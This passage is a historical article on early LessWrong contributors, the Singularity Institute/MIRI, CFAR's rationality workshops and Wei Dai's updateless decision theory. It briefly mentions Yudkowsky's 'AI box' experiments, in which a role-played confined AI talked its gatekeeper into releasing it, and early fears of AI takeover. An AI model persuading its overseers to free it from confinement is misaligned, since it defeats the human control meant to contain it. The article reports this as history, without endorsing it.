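# Early LessWrong writers who went on to shape AI safety research and institutions

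## Who were the early LessWrong writers, and where did they end up?

LessWrong is a community forum on human reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, opened it in February 2009, using his earlier blog posts as its base. Between 2009 and 2013, a small group of regular contributors moved into AI safety, the field that tries to reduce the dangers of AI, and became researchers, grantmakers and heads of organisations. Seven of them had long careers or gained wide readerships: Wei Dai, Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman, Luke Muehlhauser, Stuart Armstrong, Anna Salamon and Scott Alexander. Christiano, for example, was one of four people at a week-long mathematics workshop in Berkeley in November 2012, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the maker of ChatGPT.

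### From a blog to a forum

LessWrong came out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main authors. The blog's theme, according to *A brief history of LessWrong*, was how to move one's beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky recalls posting daily from August 2007 because he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster. He says the blog got around 250,000 page views a month. When he left to start LessWrong, he took his posts with him, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

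Readers know those posts as the Sequences. They cover probability, the psychology of error, decision theory and much philosophy, and they set the new site's vocabulary. In *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander remembered finding them shocking and exciting even though he already had a philosophy degree. Five years later they seemed to him like a very well-written introductory philosophy course, and he took the change as a sign of how much readers had absorbed without noticing.

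LessWrong differed from its parent in letting strangers publish. Yudkowsky (2009) set out the rules of the original site, which ran on code adapted from Reddit, in *About Less Wrong*. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, which raised or lowered the author's score, or "karma". An author needed 20 points to post in the main section and only two to post in the discussion area. Each vote on a main post counted for ten points, and most readers never saw comments that had fallen to minus three. Editors chose posts for the front page based on substance, clear argument and good writing. A student with no publications could therefore present an argument to Yudkowsky's readers and learn within hours what they thought of it.

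The site was never very large. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* gives a peak of just over 15,000 page views a day and places the busiest years in 2011–13. Many core members stopped posting around 2013. Some were busy with new organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, and others, including Alexander, preferred their own blogs. A team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched the site on new software in 2017, and activity recovered.

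Yudkowsky's About page is dated 23 February 2009, but Alexander remembered LessWrong launching in the first days of March, and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, also gives early March. The dates most likely differ because the site existed for a week or two before most of its readers arrived.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky had already founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit for work on safe advanced AI, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was the Institute's early name for a superintelligent AI built from the start to act on human values. Researchers now speak more often of AI alignment, the problem of making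 an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The newer term is broader because it applies to present-day chatbots as well as a future superintelligence.

The forum was part of this project from the beginning. According to LessWrong's own history, Yudkowsky had spent years arguing about AI on a mailing list and had grown frustrated with what he saw as poor reasoning there. He withdrew to do research, made less progress than he had hoped, and decided to teach reasoning skills first. He planned to build a culture that could carry on without him and supply new researchers.

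Visitors in the first weeks probably would not have guessed any of this. Yudkowsky banned discussion of human-level AI and the singularity (the idea that machine intelligence will transform the world abruptly) until the end of April 2009. LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named* records that users joked about "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The original About page named an Oxford research institute as the site's sponsor and did not mention the Singularity Institute. A later version, LessWrong's *About Less Wrong [old]*, acknowledged both.

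In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, named LessWrong as one of the programmes the Institute had used to build a movement over the previous twelve years. He said the community was now large enough to supply researchers, if the Institute could afford to hire them, and that the Institute would spend more of its money on research from 2013. He and his colleagues had also compiled a list of more than fifty pieces of original research from the forum, including Dai's work on decision theory.

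All this took place on a small budget. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011. From that conversation, Karnofsky (2011) noted rough figures of about $500,000 a year in expenses and $500,000 to $700,000 in income, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Staff said one of their main research questions was how to build a program that can keep rewriting its own source code while holding to a constant overall goal.

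Karnofsky accepted much of the argument, agreeing that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that a friendly one would be enormously beneficial. But he doubted the team, because few of its achievements impressed him and its publications were mostly in philosophy, whose relevance he questioned. The staff called this a fair view for an outsider.

### Oxford and the new philanthropy

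That first About page listed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as the sponsor. FHI was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's research institute at Oxford University, open from 2005 to 2024. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" for dangers to human survival, and his institute gave the subject a place at a university when the Singularity Institute had little academic standing.

Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates of impact to decide how to do the most good, took shape in the same years. GiveWell dates from 2007. Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2011. All three men commented often on LessWrong or on the Sequences. LessWrong's old About page lists effective altruism among the things that "spun off from the community", but Alexander, who was there, wrote that these founders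 came to LessWrong from charity work and that the forum was not a very important influence on any of them. His account deserves more trust, since he had every reason to overstate his own community's influence and didn't. He did credit the forum with spreading the movement's ideas, and reported that by 2014 some 30 per cent of its users considered themselves effective altruists.

Much more money came later from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016, and the next year it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. The OpenAI grant alone was about sixty times the Singularity Institute's annual spending at the time Karnofsky interviewed its staff.

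### The seven contributors

The table lists each person's forum name and outlines their career. Christiano's current position is confirmed as of autumn 2026. The other six entries in the last column give a recent or best-known role, which may have changed since. Occupations at the time of the first posts are most certain for Dai and Alexander.

| Name | Forum name | When first posting | Earliest documented part in AI safety | Later or present position |
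|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | Wei_Dai | Cryptography programmer | Posts on decision theory, 2009 | Independent writer, still active on LessWrong in late 2025 |
| Paul Christiano | paulfchristiano | Mathematics student | Singularity Institute workshop, November 2012 | Executive director, Alignment Research Center; board member, OpenAI Foundation; US government adviser (autumn 2026) |
| Carl Shulman | CarlShulman | Unconfirmed; in contact with Yudkowsky by 2005 | Singularity Institute, by 2011 | Adviser to Open Philanthropy (early 2020s) |
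| Luke Muehlhauser | lukeprog | Blogger | Singularity Institute researcher, then executive director, 2011 | Grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (from 2015) |
| Stuart Armstrong | Stuart_Armstrong | Mathematician | FHI researcher, by 2012 | Co-founder of the start-up Aligned AI (2022) |
| Anna Salamon | AnnaSalamon | Working with the Singularity Institute | Singularity Institute, by 2009 | Co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (2012) |
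| Scott Alexander | Yvain | Medical student | Essays on the forum, from 2009 | Psychiatrist; author of the blog Astral Codex Ten |

Christiano holds three posts at once. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would sit on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across OpenAI, and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, where he stays out of model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI. On his website, Christiano describes himself as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit he founded. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, still introduced him as its head on 16 November. The November 2012 workshop is an early contact with the field that has a firm date, but it may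 not have been his first.

Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as a researcher, as he mentions in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, and was soon answering forum users' questions as its head. Karnofsky's notes list Salamon as a full-time employee earning $36,000 a year and working with Shulman to get the Institute's ideas into academic journals. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques in workshops, took over the Institute's interest in rationality training in 2012. Alexander finished medical school in Ireland the same year, according to the EA Forum. By the end of 2012, five of the seven writers had worked at or with one of the two institutes behind the forum. The other two, Dai and Alexander, have had their influence mainly through writing.

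Several other people from the same circle became influential:

- Holden Karnofsky, the sceptical interviewer of 2011, went on to lead Open Philanthropy.
- Nate Soares became executive director of MIRI in 2015, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
- Katja Grace, whose essay on effective altruism Alexander singled out for praise, founded the forecasting project AI Impacts.
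- Andrew Critch wrote the 2020 research agenda known as ARCHES with David Krueger.
- Shane Legg co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind.

### Founders and later arrivals

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, has divided the field into four waves. The "founders" established its early institutions and ideas before about 2015. The eleven he names are Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Karnofsky, Legg, Dai, Shulman, Salamon, Alexander, Michael Vassar (a former president of the Singularity Institute) and Geoff Anders (who founded the research group Leverage). The "old guard" joined or supported them in the same period, and Ngo includes Christiano, Critch, Habryka and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in this group. The "safety scalers", including Ngo himself, entered between about 2015 and 2020, as the field became more professional and more focused on growth. The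 "newcomers" have arrived since then.

Ngo warns that the scheme rests on fuzzy impressions, some of them from gossip. The founders and the old guard overlap in time, so he separates Dai from Christiano by his own sense of who started things and who joined them. He names neither Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, nor Armstrong, who worked at FHI, but he offered only a few examples of the old guard, so their absence may mean nothing. Still, his list of eleven founders includes four of the seven writers in the table, and he entered the field after them and had no part in the early forum's successes.

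### The older mailing lists

Some of these people had discussed superintelligent machines by email a decade before LessWrong, mainly on SL4, a list Yudkowsky set up to discuss advanced AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to 6 February 2000, slightly earlier than the "around 2001" given in LessWrong's history. Some of LessWrong's first users came directly from SL4.

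Dai had the longest record. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* records him on the Cypherpunks list, a forum for cryptography and privacy, in 1994 and on the futurist Extropians list in 1997. In January 1998 he started the everything-list to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Later that year he proposed b-money, a design for digital cash that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. He was writing on SL4 by May 2002, in threads such as "supergoal stability" and, in 2004, "SIAI's direction" (SIAI was the Singularity Institute). He published his first LessWrong post on 7 April 2009.

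Dai says he began to fear an AI takeover in 1994, when he read Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* as a first-year student. He chose a career in cryptography because he assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on AI safety.

Shulman, too, had encountered the subject before LessWrong existed. In August 2005 he played the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments and let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the confined AI and could use only text to persuade him.

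Alexander came in as a reader and learned from Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whereas Dai had already worked on the same questions for years. Alexander read nearly every comment on the two sites, and he recalled learning that decision theory existed as a subject only around the time of the forum's launch.

The lists and the forum continued to share readers for a while. In December 2009, Salamon invited LessWrong users to live and work with the Singularity Institute in California (*Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, 2009), and a subscriber copied the invitation to SL4 for anyone who had not yet moved to LessWrong.

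## How did forum posting turn into a career, and what did Anna Salamon build?

The Singularity Institute could pay very few people in its early years, but it did not ask for formal qualifications, so a forum user's posts could largely take the place of a CV. In his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* in December 2011, Muehlhauser told forum users that researchers there did not need a doctorate or a post at a famous university. He preferred blog posts and working papers to journal articles because journals could delay publication by four months to two years.

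Muehlhauser's example was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Yudkowsky had posted some open problems on the forum, and readers proposed solutions and improved on one another's. A workshop and a mailing list followed, and the list was still active when Muehlhauser spoke.

In the comments on Salamon's December 2009 call for visiting fellows, one reader asked why the Institute recruited from a mostly amateur forum when it could approach people at Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the US military's research agency. Dai worried more about the Institute's neglect of formal publication. His digital cash design had collected about eighty citations, although he had posted it only to a mailing list and his homepage. But he supported himself, so he could ignore status. The Institute depended on donations, and he thought donors who were not experts in AI had little besides status to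 judge it by.

### The visiting fellows

The Institute began recruiting on LessWrong within weeks of the launch. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, a post from the spring of 2009, had an exemption from the temporary ban on discussing AI, because summer was close and the Institute wanted interns. Applicants wrote to Salamon, who did the first round of screening. The post listed many useful traits, from brilliance at mathematics to a record of running large events successfully, but applicants only had to be capable, rational and interested in reducing existential risk. One suggested project was to help build and test a rationality curriculum, which became Salamon's main work three years later.

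Fifteen forum users spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, California. It went well enough that Salamon began taking people year-round in December. The Institute paid for flights, food and a bed, but most fellows got no stipend. By May 2010, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, fellows stayed from a week to three months and applied with a CV and a few sentences on why they wanted to come. Salamon worried most that good people would rule themselves out. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had never got in touch for fear of not being good enough, and she asked readers to leave any rejection to the Institute.

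The fellows did a mixture of research and odd jobs. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks of holiday working on the website for the Singularity Summit (the Institute's annual conference), a forecasting tool called The Uncertain Future, and papers with Shulman. Another fellow spent a month teaching someone to program in C, helping with a grant application and drafting a paper on Goodhart's law, the rule that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Kaj Sotala arrived in April 2010 and sat beside Yudkowsky, who was struggling to write a book without the steady feedback he had got from blogging. With Sotala sitting beside him, Yudkowsky broke his daily word record. By 2012 Sotala was publishing for the Institute, co-writing a study of past AI predictions with Stuart Armstrong.

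One reader pointed out that a month without pay would be hard to manage. The terms must have favoured students and people with savings or flexible jobs, regardless of talent.

Karnofsky noted in February 2011 that the programme cost the Institute about $15,000 a month. A full year at that rate would have cost $180,000, more than a third of the Institute's total spending. The staff told him that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations, so the fellows were valuable as supporters as well as workers. Jasen Murray, who was running the programme by then, planned to close it in its existing form at the end of March and replace it with a "Rationality Bootcamp" from June to mid-August. He resigned at the end of that summer to start a business.

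By then, several volunteers had become paid staff. Muehlhauser, whom Louie Helm had persuaded to apply, came as an unpaid visiting fellow and was executive director within nine months of his first contact. Shulman and Helm had both done a good deal of unpaid work before Shulman became a paid researcher and Helm became director of development.

### Associates and workshops

Research associates cost the Institute still less. They kept their jobs or university places and worked on Friendly AI in their spare time. According to *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, they received no salary, though the Institute might pay for travel to a conference where they were presenting relevant work. A reader asked if this was enough for an associate to do research full time. The answer was no; the scheme was attractive because it added research at almost no cost. In its 2011 strategic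 plan, the Institute proposed recruiting more associates and having them work on open problems.

In December 2012, the Singularity Institute announced four associates. Benja Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna whose forum posts on logical uncertainty had made Muehlhauser's list of original research. Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, had worked with the Institute on and off since 2007. Mihály Barasz was at Google, and Bill Hibbard was an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had just won the Institute's $1,000 prize for a paper on AI safety. The title later came with funding. Vanessa Kosoy, a funded associate and alignment researcher based in Israel, explained in a forum comment that associates were not MIRI employees and did not know the organisation's secrets.

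Herreshoff and Barasz had just attended the Institute's first research workshop, in November 2012, with Yudkowsky and Christiano. Muehlhauser had intended it mainly to test how large a team should be and whether progress on such problems was possible at all. In a week, the four found the core of a result on self-reference. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal system strong enough to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group showed that a system could come close if it assigned probabilities to sentences. Let P(φ) be the probability that the system assigns to a sentence φ. Whenever a < P(φ) < b, the system can also assign probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between a and b. It can therefore describe its own probabilities to any precision short of perfect. The Institute cared about this result because it wanted to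 design an AI that could reason reliably about itself.

The workshops then became a way to hire researchers. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists their aims as finding researchers to employ full time, introducing more people to the subject, and making progress on open problems. In April 2013 twelve people spent three weeks trying as many problems as they could, partly so that MIRI could see who was most likely to contribute later. More workshops followed in July, November and December. The December workshop produced seven short technical reports (MIRI, *7 new technical reports and a new paper*, 2013), which built on work that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done between workshops.

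A workshop tested people in a way that a forum could not, because it is hard to hide what you don't understand during three weeks at a whiteboard with other mathematicians. But it tested a narrow skill. MIRI chose people who were good at mathematical logic because it believed the problem was one of logic.

### Nate Soares and Vladimir Slepnev

Nate Soares went through nearly every stage of this system in under two years. He was born in 1989 and worked as a programmer at Google in Seattle. He had degrees in computer science and economics but had studied only a little university mathematics. He had decided at fourteen to save the world, and he first came across the idea of existential risk when he read the Sequences, about a year before his first workshop.

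Soares described what he did next in *The mechanics of my recent productivity*. From 11 August to 12 December 2013 he studied for slightly less than 500 hours, before work, at lunch, in the evenings and at weekends. He opened seven textbooks and finished five. He read, did the exercises and wrote out the hard parts in his own words. He also reviewed the books on LessWrong, summarized two of MIRI's papers, including the one on probability and truth, and had started donating to MIRI. Anyone there could see how much he had understood and how fast he was progressing, and he wrote that he had "successfully signaled my competence and my drive to the right people".

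MIRI invited him to the first two days of the December workshop and said he could stay longer if things went well. He stayed, and helped Fallenstein with a result on "tiling agents", AI systems that build successors, or rewrite themselves, without losing their original goals. Such systems are hard to design because, as Kurt Gödel proved, a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that accepts only what it can prove therefore has trouble trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It may approve only weaker successors, so after a few generations there might be little reasoning power left.

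A few weeks later Soares became an unpaid research associate. He kept his job at Google and went on donating, because MIRI had little money for salaries and he did not think he should be first in line for one. He joined the staff on 1 April 2014. Over the following year he produced about a dozen papers. He said in one comment that he had led nine of them, but in *Taking the reins at MIRI* he said he had led half. Six were for MIRI's technical agenda, a statement of its research problems prepared for a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. On 1 June 2015, less than eighteen months after his first workshop, he succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director. Muehlhauser (2015) reported in *June 2015 Newsletter* that the board's support was unanimous.

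Soares's story is impressive but unusual, and he warned that he was a single data point. He had a well-paid job, no need for a grant, friends who put up with his absence and a long-standing interest in related areas of computer science. He also reported a lot of stress and said his performance at Google slipped from exemplary to good.

Vladimir Slepnev also worked at Google and was well known on LessWrong, where he posts as cousin_it, for his mathematical contributions to decision theory. He became a research associate hoping to do more of that mathematics, but by his own account, less of the kind he liked was going on inside the Institute than he had expected. He also received many emails about saving the world, sometimes several a day for months. He tried hard to keep up with them on top of his job, found them overwhelming, and left the programme later that year. He said this might have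 been a failure of strategy on his part.

Soares was looking for a way to save the world and learned the mathematics because MIRI said it was needed, whereas Slepnev came for the mathematics and still calls the subject an extremely fun field with little connection to the AI systems that companies now build. Timing probably also mattered, because the Institute had not yet begun its regular research workshops when Slepnev was an associate. By the time Soares arrived, it could give a newcomer a reading list, defined problems and a room full of people working on them. Slepnev's ideas still reached the field, and MIRI credited him with the main result in its later work on how programs can cooperate by proving things about each other.

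### Salamon's case for training

Salamon dealt with newcomers more than almost anyone else at the Institute, and she was also one of its public faces. The programme of the *Singularity Summit 2009* lists her talk, "Shaping the intelligence explosion", right after the introduction. Her best-known piece of writing, though, barely discusses AI.

"Humans are not automatically strategic", which she posted on LessWrong in September 2010, is about why people so often pursue their goals in ways that obviously don't work. She compares them to an eight-year-old taking a calculus test, who will fail because most possible answers are wrong and nothing steers the child towards the right ones. She argues that most things a person could do about a goal are likewise useless, and that neither evolution nor culture has given people a reliable habit of searching for the few that would help, so they form a goal,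 do something vaguely associated with it, and carry on.

She then listed what a strategic person would do. They would ask what they were trying to achieve and how they could tell if they had succeeded. They would become curious about anything that might help, find out how other people had managed it, try several methods while tracking the results, and put most of their effort into whatever worked best. They would also check that they really wanted the goal, and arrange their surroundings to stay motivated. These steps are easy to understand, but Salamon argued that people rarely take them without practice. If she was right, training might help a great deal.

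The Institute had its own reason to want such training. Muehlhauser argued in 2011 that nobody could learn about an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, by trial and error, because there might be no second chance after a failure. People would have to reason their way to the right answer in advance, on a subject that stirs up strong emotions. The staff also knew that many donors and volunteers cared about rationality but not AI, or the reverse. They planned a separate organisation, which they called "Rationality Org" until they had a better name.

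It became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in 2012. Salamon founded it with Julia Galef, a writer and podcast host who became its president; Michael Smith, who goes by Valentine; and Andrew Critch, then a mathematician at Berkeley. By December CFAR was raising its own money.

### What a workshop taught

CFAR's standard workshop lasted about four and a half days and cost around $4,000, with scholarships for some people. Participants lived together, took short classes in small groups and spent the rest of the time practising on problems from their own lives. The instructors adapted some techniques from psychology and invented others.

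One class taught "Murphyjitsu", a way of finding the weak points in a plan. It derives from the "premortem" of the psychologist Gary Klein. Suppose someone intends to finish a paper by the end of June:

1. They write down the goal and the steps they mean to take.
2. They imagine that it is July and the paper is unfinished, and they notice how surprised they feel.
3. If they are not very surprised, they ask what most likely went wrong. Perhaps a co-author never sent the data.
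4. They change the plan to deal with that, for instance by asking for the data this week and arranging a substitute in case it does not come.
5. They imagine failure again, and repeat the process until it would come as a shock.

People tend to say yes when asked whether a plan will succeed. In this method, they instead imagine that the plan has failed and notice how surprised they are, since that reaction may draw on what they know about their own record.

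"Double crux" is a technique for two people who disagree. A crux is a belief that would change a person's mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. Suppose Ana wants the town to close a shopping street to cars and Ben does not. Each looks for the beliefs their own view depends on instead of trying to refute the other's. Ana finds that she would drop the idea if it made the shops lose customers. Ben finds that losing customers is his main objection, and that he would accept the closure if the shops kept them. They now have a double crux, a factual question that both views depend on, and they can check what happened in other towns. If they still disagree about the shops, they look for a crux of that disagreement.

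The technique requires both people to be honest about why they hold their beliefs. Some disagreements also have no single crux, because each side has many weak reasons or the two sides hold different values. CFAR's staff knew this, but said that looking for cruxes was often useful even when a pair never found a shared one.

### Did the workshops work?

CFAR's most substantial study of its own results came out in December 2015. Dan Keys, who worked there, compared participants' survey answers from shortly before their workshop with their answers about a year after it. He had both surveys from 135 people. Where possible, he used questionnaires that psychologists had already validated.

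| Area | Significant improvement | No significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Happiness; life satisfaction, especially at work | Satisfaction with social life |
| Personality | Belief in one's own effectiveness; emotional stability; conscientiousness; extraversion | Openness to experience; belief that abilities can grow |
| Behaviour | Picking up useful techniques; finding emotions helpful | Measures of cognitive bias; useful conversations |
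| Productivity | Motivation at work; approach to projects | Income; hours worked |

The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the workshops caused any of this. People may sign up for such a course when they are unhappy or already making changes, and many of them would have been doing better a year later anyway. People who enjoyed the workshop may also have been more willing to fill in the second survey. Participants rated themselves, after spending a lot of money and several days among people who expected them to improve. Keys discussed some of these problems and did not present the study as conclusive.

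The cognitive bias results are the most awkward for CFAR, because the Sequences had been largely about bias and CFAR's staff hoped to make people better at forming true beliefs. Keys noted that the study had not concentrated on the quality of people's beliefs or on their effect on the world, but he found no clear gain on the few bias questions he included. The evidence suggests that attendees felt happier and more motivated a year later, but gives little reason to think that they reasoned better.

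### The turn to AI safety

CFAR at first presented itself as neutral between causes. Its instructors would help participants whether they wanted to cure a disease, start a company or be less miserable. From 2012, CFAR also ran SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers.

In December 2016 Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on existential risk, especially AI safety. She thought the field had too few people who could think clearly about it, and that CFAR could do more good by helping those people than by serving everyone equally. Some readers objected that an organisation that favoured a particular conclusion would find it harder to teach honest reasoning. Salamon took the objection seriously, and wrote in follow-up posts that CFAR should not push participants towards particular views on AI, because people who merely agreed with the field would not help it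 answer its many open questions.

The announcement built on CFAR's existing ties to AI safety. CFAR had emerged from an AI safety organisation, and in the summer of 2015 it was already working with MIRI on a fellows programme for people who wanted to do alignment research. Soares mentioned the programme when he took over as MIRI's director, and growing the research team was one of his main priorities.

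By 2019 the two organisations were running several such schemes. The summer programme took place at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. According to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, food and lodging were free, finalists had an interview, and everyone had to stay on site without major distractions. The programme was meant to teach people to find and pursue good research questions and to work with others. It resembled the house in Santa Clara ten years earlier, but its selection process was much more careful.

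AI Risk for Computer Scientists was a series of workshops for programmers. Newcomers needed no background in AI risk or rationality, according to CFAR's *May Newsletter*, and some of the material that instructors developed there became part of the standard workshop. Buck Shlegeris of MIRI helped run the series. He also did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs, so a programmer could meet a future interviewer at a workshop. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he described another of his projects, which gave people grants to study machine learning for three months so that they could move into AI safety. He later became head of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory in Berkeley.

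These programs had a clearer purpose than the original workshops, and their success was easier to check, since MIRI could count how many participants it hired. They also made the 2016 objection harder to dismiss, because the people teaching participants to weigh evidence also hoped to recruit some of them.

### Criticism and second thoughts

People who knew CFAR well have argued that its workshops were always a way of building a community and fell far short of a serious attempt to develop a science of human reasoning. Such an attempt would have needed controlled trials, tests of skill that did not depend on self-report, and a willingness to drop popular classes that failed them. The 2015 study gives this view some support, since it was CFAR's best evidence and could not settle the basic question. The same critics see some value in the workshops. One ranks them below the best of the local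 research groups that MIRI sponsored but above effective altruism conferences and university introductory courses, because people at CFAR were at least trying to work something out together.

Other complaints were more personal. In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, published a long account of her time in and around the two organisations. She described secrecy and a constant fear of catastrophe, which she believed had harmed her mental health and other people's, and compared her experience to that of Leverage Research, a group whose former members had reported psychological harm. Kosoy was sorry for what Taylor had gone through but was not convinced by the comparison. Kosoy received MIRI funding and was not involved in its daily life, so the reply is limited as evidence.

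Salamon had been thinking about related dangers for some time. Her January 2020 essay "Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles" describes how CFAR's methods had developed. It distinguishes problems that teach people more about the world as they solve them from problems that reward people for hiding part of it, from themselves or from somebody else. A tutor, for example, can get better at seeing what a student has misunderstood or at making the student feel that everything is clear, and the two may feel alike to the tutor. Salamon wished she had had this distinction when she founded CFAR.

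She applied it to AI risk. People who came to believe that the world might end within decades sometimes struggled with ordinary questions, such as whether to save for retirement, finish a degree or spend an evening with friends. Their old reasons for doing these things no longer seemed to count, and they had no good replacements. Salamon now thought that part of CFAR's job was to help people take in such ideas while keeping their common sense and decency. In 2010 she had blamed people's failures on a lack of strategy, but by 2020 she was also worried about what happened to people who acquired one too quickly.

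CFAR stopped holding its standard workshops in 2020, during the pandemic, and did little in public for several years. In 2022 Salamon posted some thoughts on why CFAR had not got further with a real art of rationality, calling them low-quality in the title.

In September 2025 she announced the organisation's return after what she described as about five years of hibernation. It now wanted to be called "A Center for Applied Rationality", so that it would no longer look like the one official home of the subject. It planned two pilot workshops, in California that November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and said it might hold many more if they went well.

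## What did Wei Dai and the decision theory threads contribute?

Wei Dai was a professional cryptographer long before LessWrong started. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he had released Crypto++, a library of encryption routines, by November 1995. He filed two patents at Microsoft in the 1990s, and in 2002 he published an attack on SSH2, a protocol for logging in securely to remote computers. His best-known work is still b-money. He has also written about AI safety independently.

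Wei Dai had long been interested in decision theory. He started threads on his everything-list about "probability and decision theory" in 1998 and "a framework for multiverse decision theory" in 2002. If every possible universe exists, many of them contain someone with exactly your memories, and you cannot tell which one you are. An AI faces a more ordinary version of this problem, because anyone who has its code can copy it.

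### Choosing in front of a predictor

Philosophers had argued since the 1960s about Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, or nothing if it expected you to take both. In causal decision theory, you count only what your choice causes, and since the money is already in place, you take both boxes. In evidential decision theory, you treat your choice as evidence of what the predictor expected, so you take only the second box. People who take only the second box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

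Few people will ever meet such a predictor, but a computer program might meet one often, since anyone with its source code can run it and see what it does. Two copies of a program may also have to deal with each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. But two identical programs with identical inputs must make the same move, so they do better to cooperate and get 2 points each than to defect and get 1 each.

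Yudkowsky had a theory for such cases, timeless decision theory, but he had not published it by the summer of 2009. People on the forum discussed it anyway, and one reader complained that nobody could make sense of references to unpublished material. Dai thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish it soon, and on 13 August he posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which combined ideas from the forum with some of his own.

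### Updateless decision theory

Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The question is what follows if S returns Y for this input rather than another output.

Any program that calls S with the input X gets Y back. The choice also fixes the output of any other code that always gives the same answers as S, such as a copy on another machine or a predictor's model of it. Dai called these effects logical consequences. He then treated the whole physical universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it. The AI cannot be sure which program that is, so its designers give it a list of candidates and a utility function U, which scores every way in which the candidates might run. S then makes its choice as follows:

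1. For each possible output Y, it estimates how the candidate programs would run if it returned Y on input X. The estimate is a probability distribution P_Y over possible histories E.
2. It computes the expected utility of Y, which is the sum of P_Y(E) × U(E) over all the histories.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

S never updates its beliefs in this procedure. An ordinary agent uses evidence to rule out the worlds in which it would have seen something else, then plans for the worlds that remain. S keeps counting the worlds an ordinary agent would rule out, as long as its output can affect them. The forum therefore came to call the proposal updateless decision theory, or UDT.

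Leaving out the update usually makes no difference. Dai gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the actual outcome. S chooses the answers that would score best on average over every possible order of the balls. Each answer is the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. If the first ball is red, S answers 4/9, as an agent that updated on the draw would.

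Dai acknowledged what he had left out. S relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge consequences it cannot calculate, and nobody knew how to write one. Somebody would also have to translate human preferences into preferences about how programs run.

### Counterfactual mugging

Updating does matter in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a puzzle that another regular, Vladimir Nesov, posted five months before Dai's proposal. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Nesov's version swaps heads and tails. You know nothing about this until Omega appears, explains the rules and tells you that the coin has landed heads.

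Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being someone who would refuse is worth nothing. After heads, paying looks like a loss of $100, because the coin has already landed and Nesov specified that you will never meet Omega again.

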